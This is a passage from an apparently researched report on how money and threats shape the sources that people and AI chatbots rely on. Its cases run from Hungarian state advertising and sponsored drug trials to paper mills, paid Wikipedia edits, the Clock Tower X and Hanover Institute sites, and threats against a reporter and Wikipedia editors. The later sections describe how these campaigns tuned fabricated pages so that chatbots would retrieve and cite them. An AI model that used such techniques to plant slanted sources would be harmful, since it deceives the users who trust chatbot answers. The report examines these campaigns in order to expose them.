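Local loyalty is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manufacturer that is a town's main employer might advertise heavily there, and readers might also prefer not to hear about its faults. Even so, the case is similar to that of the air purifier reviewer. Beattie and colleagues also present suggestive evidence that lower coverage increased deaths in car accidents.

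They also found that the bias was smaller where newspapers competed with each other for readers, but larger where they competed with online platforms for advertising, presumably because a newspaper with fewer advertisers is more afraid of losing one. If chatbots keep readers away from publishers' sites, they could weaken the protection that competition for readers provides and increase the pressure to please advertisers.

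### Sudden changes of owner in Hungary

Readers' tastes usually change slowly, so if state advertising in a newspaper jumps in the month the paper changes hands, its readers are probably not the reason. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, studied such jumps in Hungary by comparing where state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, advertised with where private firms did. If both kinds of firm were only trying to reach customers, a change of owner should have affected the advertising of both or neither.

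A 2017 working paper found that Hungarian state-owned firms favoured Lajos Simicska's companies when they bought advertising. Simicska was a former roommate of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and owned a large business group. In 2011 the group bought *Metropol*, a free newspaper. Within a month, state-owned firms raised *Metropol*'s share of their newspaper advertising from 20% to 50%, while its share of private advertising stayed low. Simicska had also bought several billboard companies in 2009. After Orbán's party won the 2010 election, the billboard companies' share of state-owned firms' billboard advertising rose from 30% to over 80%, while their share of private firms' stayed below 30%. Billboards carry no articles, so the government could not have been rewarding them for conservative journalism.

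Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly in February 2015, and the favours stopped immediately. The share of state-owned firms' print advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies dropped from 60% to 20%. His main daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, had covered government corruption scandals about as little as a smaller right-wing paper that he did not own. After the break, the share of its articles about these scandals rose to the much higher level of the main left-wing daily.

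The reverse happened at *Origo*, one of Hungary's two leading news sites. In 2016 a business group connected to the central bank's governor, a political ally of Orbán, bought the site. State-owned firms then sharply increased their advertising there, though it had gained no readers. Its coverage of corruption fell compared with that of a similarly large site.

Readers' tastes can't explain the change in *Magyar Nemzet*'s coverage, because its readers did not turn against the government overnight. But its owner, Simicska, turned against the government at the same moment as he lost the advertising. He was insulting Orbán in interviews and might have wanted tougher coverage even if the money had kept coming. Several of the paper's leading journalists resigned on the day of the break, which could also have changed what it printed. To separate the effects of money and conviction, Szeidl and Szucs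 built a mathematical model of owners' choices and fitted it to changes in coverage under the same owner. They concluded that ideology and the exchange of favours were both important, though their estimate of how much each contributed depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, government advertising also has a slower effect, which is to make media companies more profitable for the government's friends, who then have more reason to buy them.

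Some private advertising may have been political too. Atlatszo, a Hungarian investigative news site, reported in 2018 that a food chain and a drug manufacturer had received a message to stop advertising on Hír TV, another of Simicska's outlets. Its anonymous sources also described a threat to restrict sales of a company's product unless the company moved some advertising to pro-government media. If private firms generally gave in to such demands, comparing them with state-owned firms would understate the government's favours. In the print and billboard markets, though, private firms did not change where they advertised after the 2015 break.

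In their working paper, Szeidl and Szucs also used the Hungarian data to estimate τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's formula, at about 1.9. They counted the waste from advertising in the wrong places, which averaged between 9% and 33% of advertising spending. With τ at 1.9, silencing the five outlets in the earlier example would cost $19 million instead of $15 million. A company that paid a reviewer through an ordinary advertising contract might waste much less, because its ads would reach people interested in its products.

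After the break with Simicska, Orbán's allies spread the favoured media, previously under one owner, across several investors with no close business ties to each other. These investors bought or founded outlets, and state-owned firms advertised in them. A developer who counted owners would conclude that these sources were independent, but the government could increase or withdraw the income of all of them.

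Money continued to go to politically loyal outlets. *The Restructuring of the Hungarian Media System* (Urbán, 2024) describes state intervention in the media market as systemic. *New Report Reveals Political Influence Skewing Financial Outcomes in Hungarian Media* (MJRC, 2025) found that pro-government outlets, especially broadcasters and print publishers, had higher profit margins and easier access to bank loans. Independent media struggled to break even, and many relied on donations and grants. These differences do not show how either group would have fared if advertising had been politically neutral. Some private firms still advertised in independent outlets with affluent readers.

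### Company money in medical research

A company that funds a study can influence its findings before any journalist hears of them. Chatbots often rely on published research to answer medical questions, and so do the doctors and reporters whose writing they learn from. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has compared drug and medical device studies paid for by the manufacturer with other studies. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

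Companies may choose to test the drugs that are most likely to work, and a researcher who honestly reports a good result has not changed a conclusion for money, so this difference does not measure capture. A company can also improve its chances by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative, or by publishing only its successful trials, and every sentence in the published paper may still be true. Reviewers usually look for weaknesses such as poor randomisation, or doctors who knew which patients had received the drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these standard checks could not explain the bias they found, so a chatbot that scored studies only on them would not correct for it.

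Another of their comparisons comes closer to measuring capture. They checked whether each paper's conclusions matched its own results, which largely rules out the choice of drug and the design of the trial as explanations. Conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. If 90 out of 100 independent papers had matching conclusions, about 75 out of 100 sponsored papers would. The evidence is thinner here, with only six papers and a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.98, the upper end of which is close to no difference. A mismatch still matters to readers who accept the conclusion without checking it against the results, and a language model may repeat that conclusion unchecked when it summarises a paper from its abstract.

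The review covers 75 papers, but it doesn't establish how much sponsorship adds to a drug's apparent effect. WONCA's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, notes that 19 papers reported on the size of drugs' effects. The reviewers could not combine the results because they varied and the papers reported their data in different ways.

### Paper mills and journal editors

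Sponsored research normally involves real patients and real measurements, whereas paper mills sell fraudulent research papers, typically to people who need publications for their careers. Brokers help place the papers, and some journals publish almost anything for a fee. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, studied this trade as an organised business rather than as individual lapses.

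The researchers looked for patterns unlikely to arise from honest publishing, such as networks of articles that share duplicated images. According to daily.dev's summary of the paper, the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles every 15 years. At those rates, suspected fraud would quadruple in three years and the whole literature would grow by about 15%. Part of the growth in suspected fraud could come from better detection, since investigators can count only the articles they have learned to recognise. Any fraud that leaves no duplicated images or other traces would be missed, making the true number higher than the count.

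Editors decide which articles a journal accepts, so a corrupt editor can give a false paper the reputation of an honest journal. At PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, 0.25% of the editors handled 30.2% of the articles the journal later retracted. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this. Bribery would explain it, but so would editors who accepted papers from friends or barely read what they approved. Retractions may also cluster because a publisher that finds one bad paper then checks the others its editor accepted. The figures are a reason to investigate these editors, but they include no payment records like Montesinos's receipts, so they can't show on their own that the editors took bribes.

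If a paper mill does pay editors, its task is much easier than Montesinos's was with television, because it needs only one editor to accept a paper, whereas he needed every popular channel to stay silent. After a rejection, the mill can try another editor or journal. The thousands of honest editors at a large journal offer little protection if a few dishonest ones can publish papers under the journal's name.

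Most customers of paper mills presumably want a publication on their CV and don't care what anyone believes about the subject. Their success shows that many false papers can pass review, but not that someone could plant a particular false claim and get people to accept it. A fake paper about an obscure protein may go unread for years, but competitors would notice a fake test of a popular air purifier and might try to repeat it.

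Fraudulent papers bought to advance careers can still mislead AI systems, because programs that collect scientific text take in a paper whatever its buyer's motive. Richardson said in Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise* that researchers have "no clue" what will enter the literature and "what's going to be used to train future AI models". A retraction helps only if developers check for it, and many fraudulent papers are never retracted. *Fraudulent publication growth is outpacing legitimate science* (2025), an account of the research by the science editors' association EASE, reports that the problem is far larger than the measures meant to contain it.

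## Documented payments to shape what AI systems read

Montesinos bought television channels to influence Peruvian voters. Some recent buyers have also intended to influence chatbots, and at least one contract mentions them explicitly. Buyers can either pay people whose work a chatbot may already read, or create a new source and hope the chatbot reads it.

### Paying people who already have an audience

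In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had arranged paid changes to Wikipedia articles through a network of 26 accounts. *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), a note from Citizen Lab, a research group whose staff spoke to the Bureau, describes the work as paying an editor to launder pages for high-profile clients.

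The clients benefited from Wikipedia's reputation without Wikipedia's consent. A corrupt journal editor similarly lets buyers use a journal's reputation, but anyone who notices a bad Wikipedia edit can undo it, so buyers there want edits that nobody notices. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab says that people easily spot blatant changes, while small ones make a story seem credible because they are hardly noticeable. Once such a change has spread, he says, "it becomes really hard to claw it back."

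A paid edit can end up in a training corpus if it is still on Wikipedia when a developer copies the site. Citizen Lab mentions no test of whether Portland's edits changed a chatbot's answers. Such a test would be difficult because a softened sentence about a billionaire contains no distinctive phrase to look for in the answers.

The evidence of payment is weaker in a case from Latin America. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT translate Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. The resulting articles criticised the United States over issues such as homelessness, fentanyl and tariffs. Latin American news sites often published them the same day, especially before the 2024 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Peru. OpenAI lists 19 articles. Fourteen appeared in four Peruvian outlets, including six in the newspaper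 *La República*, and the rest appeared in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. Almost all the sites credited the same person, whom some identified as the legal representative of a company that OpenAI believes to be Chinese.

OpenAI says some of the articles may have been paid for, because one was labelled "patrocinado" (sponsored) and the users asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI gives no sums, and editors may have accepted other articles without payment.

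It also describes no test of whether the articles reached an AI system. They probably had a good chance of doing so, since they were ordinary text on established news sites. OpenAI uncovered the operation because the people behind it relied on ChatGPT. If they had hired human translators instead, OpenAI would have had no accounts to investigate.

Sponsors have also paid social media creators to talk about AI itself. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by the magazine *Wired* into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group backed by major figures in the American technology industry. In the first phase of its campaign, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies reportedly offered some of them thousands of dollars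 per video to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. The suggested scripts had creators give this warning while cooking or looking after children. Some creators turned the offers down. Some posts carried an advertising label but did not make clear who was paying.

Groups that worry about the dangers of AI also fund creators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, openly advertises grants for online content about AI through its Digital Media Accelerator programme. A grant to make a video on a subject leaves the creator more freedom than a script supplied by the funder, though a creator who hopes for a second grant has a reason not to disappoint the funder. For both sides, it matters whether the creator could have reached the opposite conclusion and kept the money. Payment alone doesn't show this, because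 sponsors look for people who already agree with them.

Both efforts are aimed at human viewers. Any influence on AI systems would be a side effect, for example if a developer trained a model on transcripts of the videos.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

A newspaper or a creator can refuse an offer, ask for more money or tell a reporter. A buyer who pays a contractor to fabricate a source avoids these problems.

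In September 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X through the German branch of the advertising group Havas. Clock Tower X is run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The terms are public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence the American public for a foreign government to register with the US Justice Department and file their contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Clock Tower X agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations", which means Israel was paying to change how chatbots present certain subjects.

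Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* lists nine brands that the company had created by early January 2026, eight of them websites. The Washington Examiner later counted 11 sites. Each has its own theme. Econora covers trade, Justorium covers law, Paxpoint presents Israel as a country seeking peace, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which concludes that they were made mainly for machines.

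Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that the team used an imitation AI platform to design the sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built the platform and checked whether it drew on their pages. The team found that an AI system was most likely to pick up text that was tightly organised, factual in tone and based on solid sources. Careful independent reviewers write in much the same way, so a filter based only on style would have trouble telling their work from the campaign's.

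Every site has a notice at the foot of the page stating that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel, although the sites' names and design suggest independent organisations. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, click on the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find the notice.

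Published figures for the contract run from $6 million to $46.5 million, mainly because it kept growing. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported the original $6 million, for work up to 31 December 2025. Poulson found that a filing dated 26 December raised the total to $9 million, which the Washington Examiner breaks down into a $6 million fee and a $3 million advertising budget. By May 2026, The Intercept reported, Clock Tower X had received over $15 million. A filing that Clock Tower X (2026) made in June then listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October:

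7 × $4.5 million = $31.5 million

Adding the $15 million already received gives $46.5 million, the figure Drop Site News uses. This also fits the "more than $45 million" that Ynet quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sum is right only if the $15 million includes none of the April or May payments. That would be true if the $9 million was a second contract on top of the first $6 million one, rather than an increase to the first contract, as Poulson describes it. When the company filed the schedule, the payments for July to October were still to come.

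Most of this money did not clearly go towards influencing chatbots. The Intercept traced where Clock Tower X sent much of the first $15 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| SparkFire Technologies | $6 million | AI-written text messages to Americans |
| Portman Road Strategies | just under $5 million | media placement, consulting, polling and advertising |
| Three Tech, a software company | close to $500,000 | not specified |
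| Salem Media Representatives | over $500,000 | advertising |

The Intercept gives no separate figure for the websites. Some of Portman Road's fee may have gone towards them, since its owner also leads the firm that supplied most of Clock Tower X's staff. The text messages often linked to the sites, so the two kinds of work overlap. But the texts and the Salem advertising alone took more than 40% of the $15 million. The original contract also required at least 80% of the content to suit Generation Z on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. The June filing describes every monthly payment as "Digital Advertising". The $46.5 million is best read as the price of a broad publicity campaign that included work on chatbots.

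The contract also calls for Clock Tower X to work Israel's messages into the output of Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Ynet reports that Salem and Parscale deny paying hosts to say anything specific about Israel, and say the money bought online advertising. Many Salem hosts have supported Israel for years, so favourable programmes would not show that the money had changed anything. A comparison of what the same hosts said before and after September 2025, like the one Szeidl and Szucs made for Hungarian newspapers, would be better evidence.

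Parscale is open about the websites' purpose. He told the Washington Examiner that his filings disclose the work, that it corrects false claims by Iran, and that putting accurate information into search and AI systems is "ethical and critical". Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that people cannot persuade an AI system directly and can only make their facts easier for it to retrieve. Even if the pages were accurate, they would still present one party's selection of facts under 11 names.

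### A think tank with no named researchers

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy publishes reports on Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. It has no legal existence, physical address or publicly identified staff, according to *Guardian* reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*. The *Guardian* counted 124 reports in nine days in August 2026, totalling more than 560,000 words.

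Piro, a New York media company that works for the Israeli government's advertising agency through Havas, distributes the institute's material. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's filings. The first, from April 2026, was worth $900,000 and covered a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", with $400,000 of it for video production. The second, from July, provided $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The filings don't show that Israel paid the full amounts, or that either order was only for the institute.

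Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, a summary of the investigation that first exposed the institute, links the institute's articles to the $100,000 order. If that order paid for only those 124 reports, each cost about $800. Later reports would lower the average, and any money from the larger order would raise it.

AI probably did most of the writing. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* ran three articles through the AI-text detector Pangram, which classed everything but the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 articles through another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but these two agreed, and 14 long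 reports a day would be a remarkable pace for human researchers.

The evidence that the institute was built for language models is circumstantial, because Piro's filings do not mention them. 404 Media found that the institute's website includes an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" and says it maps the sources models read, including Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and product reviews, and ranks them by how much they shape the models' answers. Many of the institute's titles are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?"

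The reports are more careful than crude propaganda. Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) finds that 19 of 36 popular YouTube videos state at least one disputed claim as fact. Of 50 such claims, it classes 30 as favouring the Palestinian account and 19 the Israeli one. It describes its method and acknowledges that an AI model did much of the coding and that some of its counts do not measure bias. Responsible Statecraft notes that another report finds weak evidence for Benjamin Netanyahu's own claim that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents.

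Other reports frame a finding so that it looks less certain. In its report on starvation, quoted by 404 Media, the institute argues that six documents from five organisations are only "a count of assertions", because each organisation gathered material and applied its own threshold. A critic could reply that several organisations reaching the same conclusion separately is a good reason to believe it. A chatbot that repeated the institute's argument would make the finding seem weaker without saying anything plainly false.

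Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told *Politico* that Israel had hired the firm to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the institute calls itself government-funded and does not claim to be independent or neutral. It says it leaves out researchers' names because readers should judge the sources instead of the author, and because the subject attracts harassment. Harassment is a reasonable concern, but without names nobody can check whether the researchers exist or know the subject.

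### Whether chatbots used the sites

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its sites, but would not provide data. Journalists have run their own tests:

| Who ran the test | Sites | Cited the sites | Did not cite them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Clock Tower X | none | ChatGPT |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | none | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Drop Site News | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | not reported |
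| *Politico*, according to Politis | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | not reported |
| The Jerusalem Post | Hanover Institute | Perplexity | Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Midlane (2026), in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* | Hanover Institute | none | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity |

The results disagree even for the same chatbot and the same institute. The testers asked different questions on different days, and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that what Claude finds on the web can vary from moment to moment. The wording of a question can also determine the result. Perplexity relied heavily on the institute when The Jerusalem Post asked it "Is the IDF the most moral army?", which is nearly the title of one of the institute's reports. Someone who worded a question about Israeli military conduct differently might never have seen the institute's material.

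In the clearest example, Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, a Clock Tower X site, as its top source. This shows that a fabricated site can become a chatbot's top source, but Perplexity might have reached the same answer from other pages. To check, a tester would have to ask the question many times, with and without Allyvia among the pages Perplexity could retrieve. None of these reports describes such a comparison.

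There is even less evidence that the sites affected what models learned in training. Responsible Statecraft, citing an investigation by Drop Site News, writes that Copilot and Gemini "had been successfully trained" on the Clock Tower X material. Drop Site News called the material "a drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl's data, though it added that a few documents might be enough to manipulate a model. A page in Common Crawl has not necessarily reached any model's training corpus. Politis similarly warns about the Hanover Institute that a citation does not prove a model was trained on the cited page.

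Chatbots did not always pass on the information in the sponsor notices. Drop Site News asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, which had a notice at the foot of the page. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned Paxpoint's link to Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

### Buying or fabricating

The air purifier company could make the same choice. It could pay the respected reviewer not to mention the ozone, or set up a "clean air institute" to promote the machine with charts and footnotes.

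Fabricating a page is probably cheaper than paying someone else for content. If the whole $1 million in Piro's work orders had gone into the first 124 Hanover reports, each would have cost about $8,000; if only the smaller order had, each would have cost about $800. Build American AI's agencies reportedly offered thousands of dollars for a single video, and a Peruvian tabloid charged Montesinos $5,000 for a full-page article in the 1990s. But a page on an unknown site may need advertising and links before people or search engines find it, and those could easily cost more than writing the page.

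Fabricating has less of a speed advantage over buying than it seems. The Hanover Institute published its 124 reports in nine days, but Latin American news sites also ran the translated articles within hours. Buying is slow mainly at the start, when the sponsor has to find a willing seller. Fabricating is faster when the sponsor wants many pages on many questions, because no editor has to agree to each one.

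With human readers, a real source such as *La República* has the advantage of existing trust, which the Hanover Institute lacked when it began. But a fabricated source can imitate the signs of authority. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that the institute was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank" and that language models favour the statistics and citations its articles contain. Perplexity's use of Allyvia suggests that a chatbot may sometimes accept such signs when an attentive reader would ask who was behind the source.

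Some operators steal experts' authority instead of paying for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and the genuine scholarship made the index look respectable. Few people saw the social media posts promoting the institute, and OpenAI reports no test of whether chatbots used the site's content.

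The risk of exposure differs between bought and fabricated sources. Buying a source involves at least one other person, who knows about the deal and may keep a receipt. But the page may look like all the others on the site, as Fittarelli observed of small Wikipedia edits. A fabricated source needs no outside accomplice, but an investigator can examine its domain name, its lack of staff and the sudden appearance of many articles. Politis reports that *Politico* found a copy of the Hanover Institute's homepage on the website of Res, a Seattle company that helps organisations appear in AI answers. Once exposed, a fabricated source is easier for developers to block, since they lose no honest work by doing so. But exposure does more damage to a newspaper than to an invented institute, which has little reputation to lose and which its contractor can replace.

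These cases are a biased sample of what sponsors do. Clock Tower X and Piro registered as foreign agents and labelled their sites, as American law requires. OpenAI found the other two operations because the people running them used ChatGPT. An American manufacturer that paid an American reviewer through an ordinary advertising contract would not appear on a foreign-agent register and might never use a chatbot to arrange it. Fabricated institutes may outnumber paid reviewers in the public record simply because they are easier to find.

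The sample may also exaggerate how much of this activity comes from one government. A researcher quoted by Ynet expects Israel to spend more than any other country on influence efforts in the US that are known to the US government. That comparison omits countries that pay for such work without registering it.

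## Documented threats and lawsuits against reporters and Wikipedia editors

Payments often leave a contract or a filing behind, but a threat usually leaves no public trace unless the recipient keeps the messages and publishes them. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, did so in March 2026, after gamblers tried to make him rewrite a short report about a missile. A large sum of money depended on his wording. The gamblers had no interest in any AI system, but some AI systems also depend on single reports.

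### Bets on a missile strike

On 10 March an Iranian missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Fabian wrote on his newspaper's live blog that the missile had hit open ground and hurt nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened after he published that report.

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count as a strike, even if debris landed in Israel and caused damage. People who had bet "no" therefore stood to win if the explosion had come from an intercepted missile. According to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), they would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Holders of a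 particular cryptocurrency token vote on disputed bets. They had Fabian's report and a video of the explosion, but one bettor pointed out that the Israeli military's daily summary had not mentioned a strike.

Fabian puts the amount wagered at over $14 million, and Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* puts it at $23.1 million. The Washington Post found that only about $200,000 was at stake when the day ended. Bettors added another $7 million over the following days while they argued about the result. The larger totals may count the same money each time it changed hands. The stakes grew mostly after Fabian had published his report, so he could not have known to take special care with that sentence.

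The first messages to Fabian were polite. A man calling himself Aviv emailed to say that local authorities now believed an interceptor fragment had fallen, and asked him to update his report. Fabian replied that the military had told him it was a warhead, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large explosion. A day later "Daniel" made the same request, promised that Fabian would gain a good source, and complained that another news site was already quoting the report.

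Somebody then forged a reply in which Fabian appeared to thank Daniel, confirm that Israel had intercepted the missile and promise a correction. The screenshot spread on X, where people asked Fabian whether it was real. If the voters had believed it, the bettors might not have needed Fabian's cooperation.

A journalist at another outlet also passed on a request to change the report, without knowing the reason. When he questioned the acquaintance who had asked him, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian.

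Just after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began sending Fabian threats on WhatsApp. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He also wrote that if Fabian changed the report, he could end the matter "with money in your pocket". Dal Bó and colleagues modelled this combination of bribe and threat. Haim described Fabian's neighbourhood and family, set several deadlines and wrote, "You are the only one responsible for your life." Someone posing as a lawyer also phoned and claimed that an American company wanted Fabian investigated for manipulating the market.

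Fabian went to the police and published the messages. He told The Washington Post that he had wondered whether to change the report, since the detail hardly mattered, but expected the gamblers to return with more demands. Calcalist, however, reports that he never considered changing it. He told Calcalist that the threats stopped because he had gone public and the police had acted. In an NPR interview, KWIT's *People who had placed online bets on the war* (2026), he said the police had identified the sender from a phone number.

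Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities. On 16 March it was still taking bets on the strike, at odds that strongly favoured "yes". According to Particle News' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*, the military later confirmed that the missile had not been intercepted.

### What made the report worth attacking

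Normally, hardly anyone would care whether a harmless explosion came from a missile or a fragment, but two traders each stood to win about $400,000 if the bet resolved to "no". That was far more than a newspaper could earn from a short live-blog post. The traders also knew whose words they needed to change and roughly how long they had.

Kate Knibbs, a writer at *Wired*, said in On Point's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics* that these bets can depend on "how individual journalists word their stories". Other bets depend on a single map or instrument:

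- In November 2025 a false Russian advance appeared on a map of Ukraine that Polymarket was using to settle a bet, then vanished after the payout, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The Institute for the Study of War, the Washington think tank that publishes the map, called the edit unauthorised, as NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports. Responsible Statecraft attributes it to an apparent intervention by one of the institute's staff.
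- In April 2026 a weather sensor near a Paris airport jumped 4°C in twelve minutes, and one bettor made almost €30,000. Euronews (2026) reports that France's weather service suspected tampering and filed a complaint with the police.

The map was wrong for less than a day, but that was long enough for the bet to pay out. The Institute for the Study of War now labels its map as provisional while staff are editing it, according to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*. The label would help only if the people or programs settling bets waited for the final version.

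A chatbot that answers a question about Beit Shemesh from one live-blog post depends on that post even more than Polymarket's voters did. Usually no money changes hands because of the chatbot's answer, so an attacker would need another reason to care about it. But if software acted on the answer, the attacker could have a financial reason. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent order 20,000 of the ozone-emitting air purifiers whenever the best-known review mentions no safety fault, and the manufacturer earns $30 on each. Leaving out the ozone figure is then worth $600,000 to the manufacturer on a single order. If the reviewer restored the figure a week later, chatbots could answer correctly again, but the retailer would already have the purifiers.

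The comparison has limits. The bet did not depend on Fabian's report alone. A chatbot that reads several reports is also harder to mislead by changing one, unless the others merely quote it, as the site Daniel complained about did. A threat like Haim's would probably work best against systems that look up recent, little-reported events.

### An Indian news agency's suit over its Wikipedia article

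Fabian had an employer, an editor and a newspaper that could publish the threats. Most Wikipedia editors are volunteers protected by pseudonyms, and a lawsuit can expose their identities.

In July 2024 the parent company of Asian News International (ANI), a large Indian news agency, sued the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, for about $240,000. Wikipedia's article reported that others had accused ANI of serving as a propaganda tool for the Indian government and of spreading material from fake news sites. ANI also sued three editors. The courts then made several orders:

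| Date | Court | Order |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Delhi High Court | Identify the three editors within two weeks |
| October 2024 | Delhi High Court | Take down a separate Wikipedia article about the lawsuit within 36 hours |
| 2 April 2025 | Delhi High Court | Remove the disputed statements about ANI |
| 17 April 2025 | Supreme Court | Cancel the order to remove the statements, because it was too broad |
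| 9 May 2025 | Supreme Court | Cancel the takedown of the article about the lawsuit |

The Foundation did not hand over the names when first ordered to. In September 2024 the judge warned that he could have the government block Wikipedia in India. Two months later the two sides agreed that the Foundation would deliver the court papers to the editors itself and give the editors' details to the judge under seal. This kept the details from ANI for the time being.

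ANI argues that the article is false and malicious, and that Wikipedia's editing restrictions prevented anyone from correcting it. The Delhi High Court largely agreed in April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Delhi High Court ordered Wikimedia Foundation to remove defamatory content* reports that the court found the statements misrepresented opinion pieces and violated Wikipedia's neutrality policy. On appeal, the judges added that Wikipedia must remove false material within 36 hours of a court order, according to Courtbook's *Delhi High Court partially upholds order against Wikipedia for allegedly defamatory content*. A business that has been wrongly accused by anonymous people does need some way to hold them accountable.

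The disputed Wikipedia passage attributed its accusations to others and cited several news organisations, including the BBC. ANI did not include those organisations in its complaint. Wikipedia had restricted editing after new accounts repeatedly deleted the same material.

If the passage is false, removing it would be a correction, not capture. No court has finally decided whether it is false. The Supreme Court allowed ANI to make a new request for removal, to be considered "on its own merits", Maktoob Media reports. In its May ruling on the other article, the court called the takedown "disproportionate", according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025).

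The order to identify the editors came before anyone had established that they had defamed ANI. Volunteers earn nothing for writing on Wikipedia, so the threat of a $240,000 lawsuit could lead one to delete a sentence even if it is true. Other editors could avoid articles about litigious companies.

The article about the lawsuit was unavailable from 21 October 2024 until May 2025. A developer who copied Wikipedia during those months would have missed the article, though news reports about the case remained online.

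The suit is still unresolved. The Delhi High Court's order of 28 March 2026 in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Wikimedia Foundation Inc & Ors* (2026) lists applications by the Foundation and another defendant to have the suit rejected without a trial. The next hearing is due on 27 January 2027.

### Attempts to identify editors in the United States

Political groups and legislators have also tried to find out who edits Wikipedia. In January 2025 *The Forward*, an American Jewish newspaper, reported on documents in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to "identify and target" editors whom it accused of abusing their position to spread antisemitism. The proposed methods included facial recognition and searches of leaked usernames and passwords. The documents do not show that Heritage identified anyone.

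In August 2025 James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about organised efforts to slant articles. They asked for identifying information, such as names and IP addresses, on editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. They cited research on anti-Israel editing and on pro-Kremlin material, which they noted could affect chatbot training.

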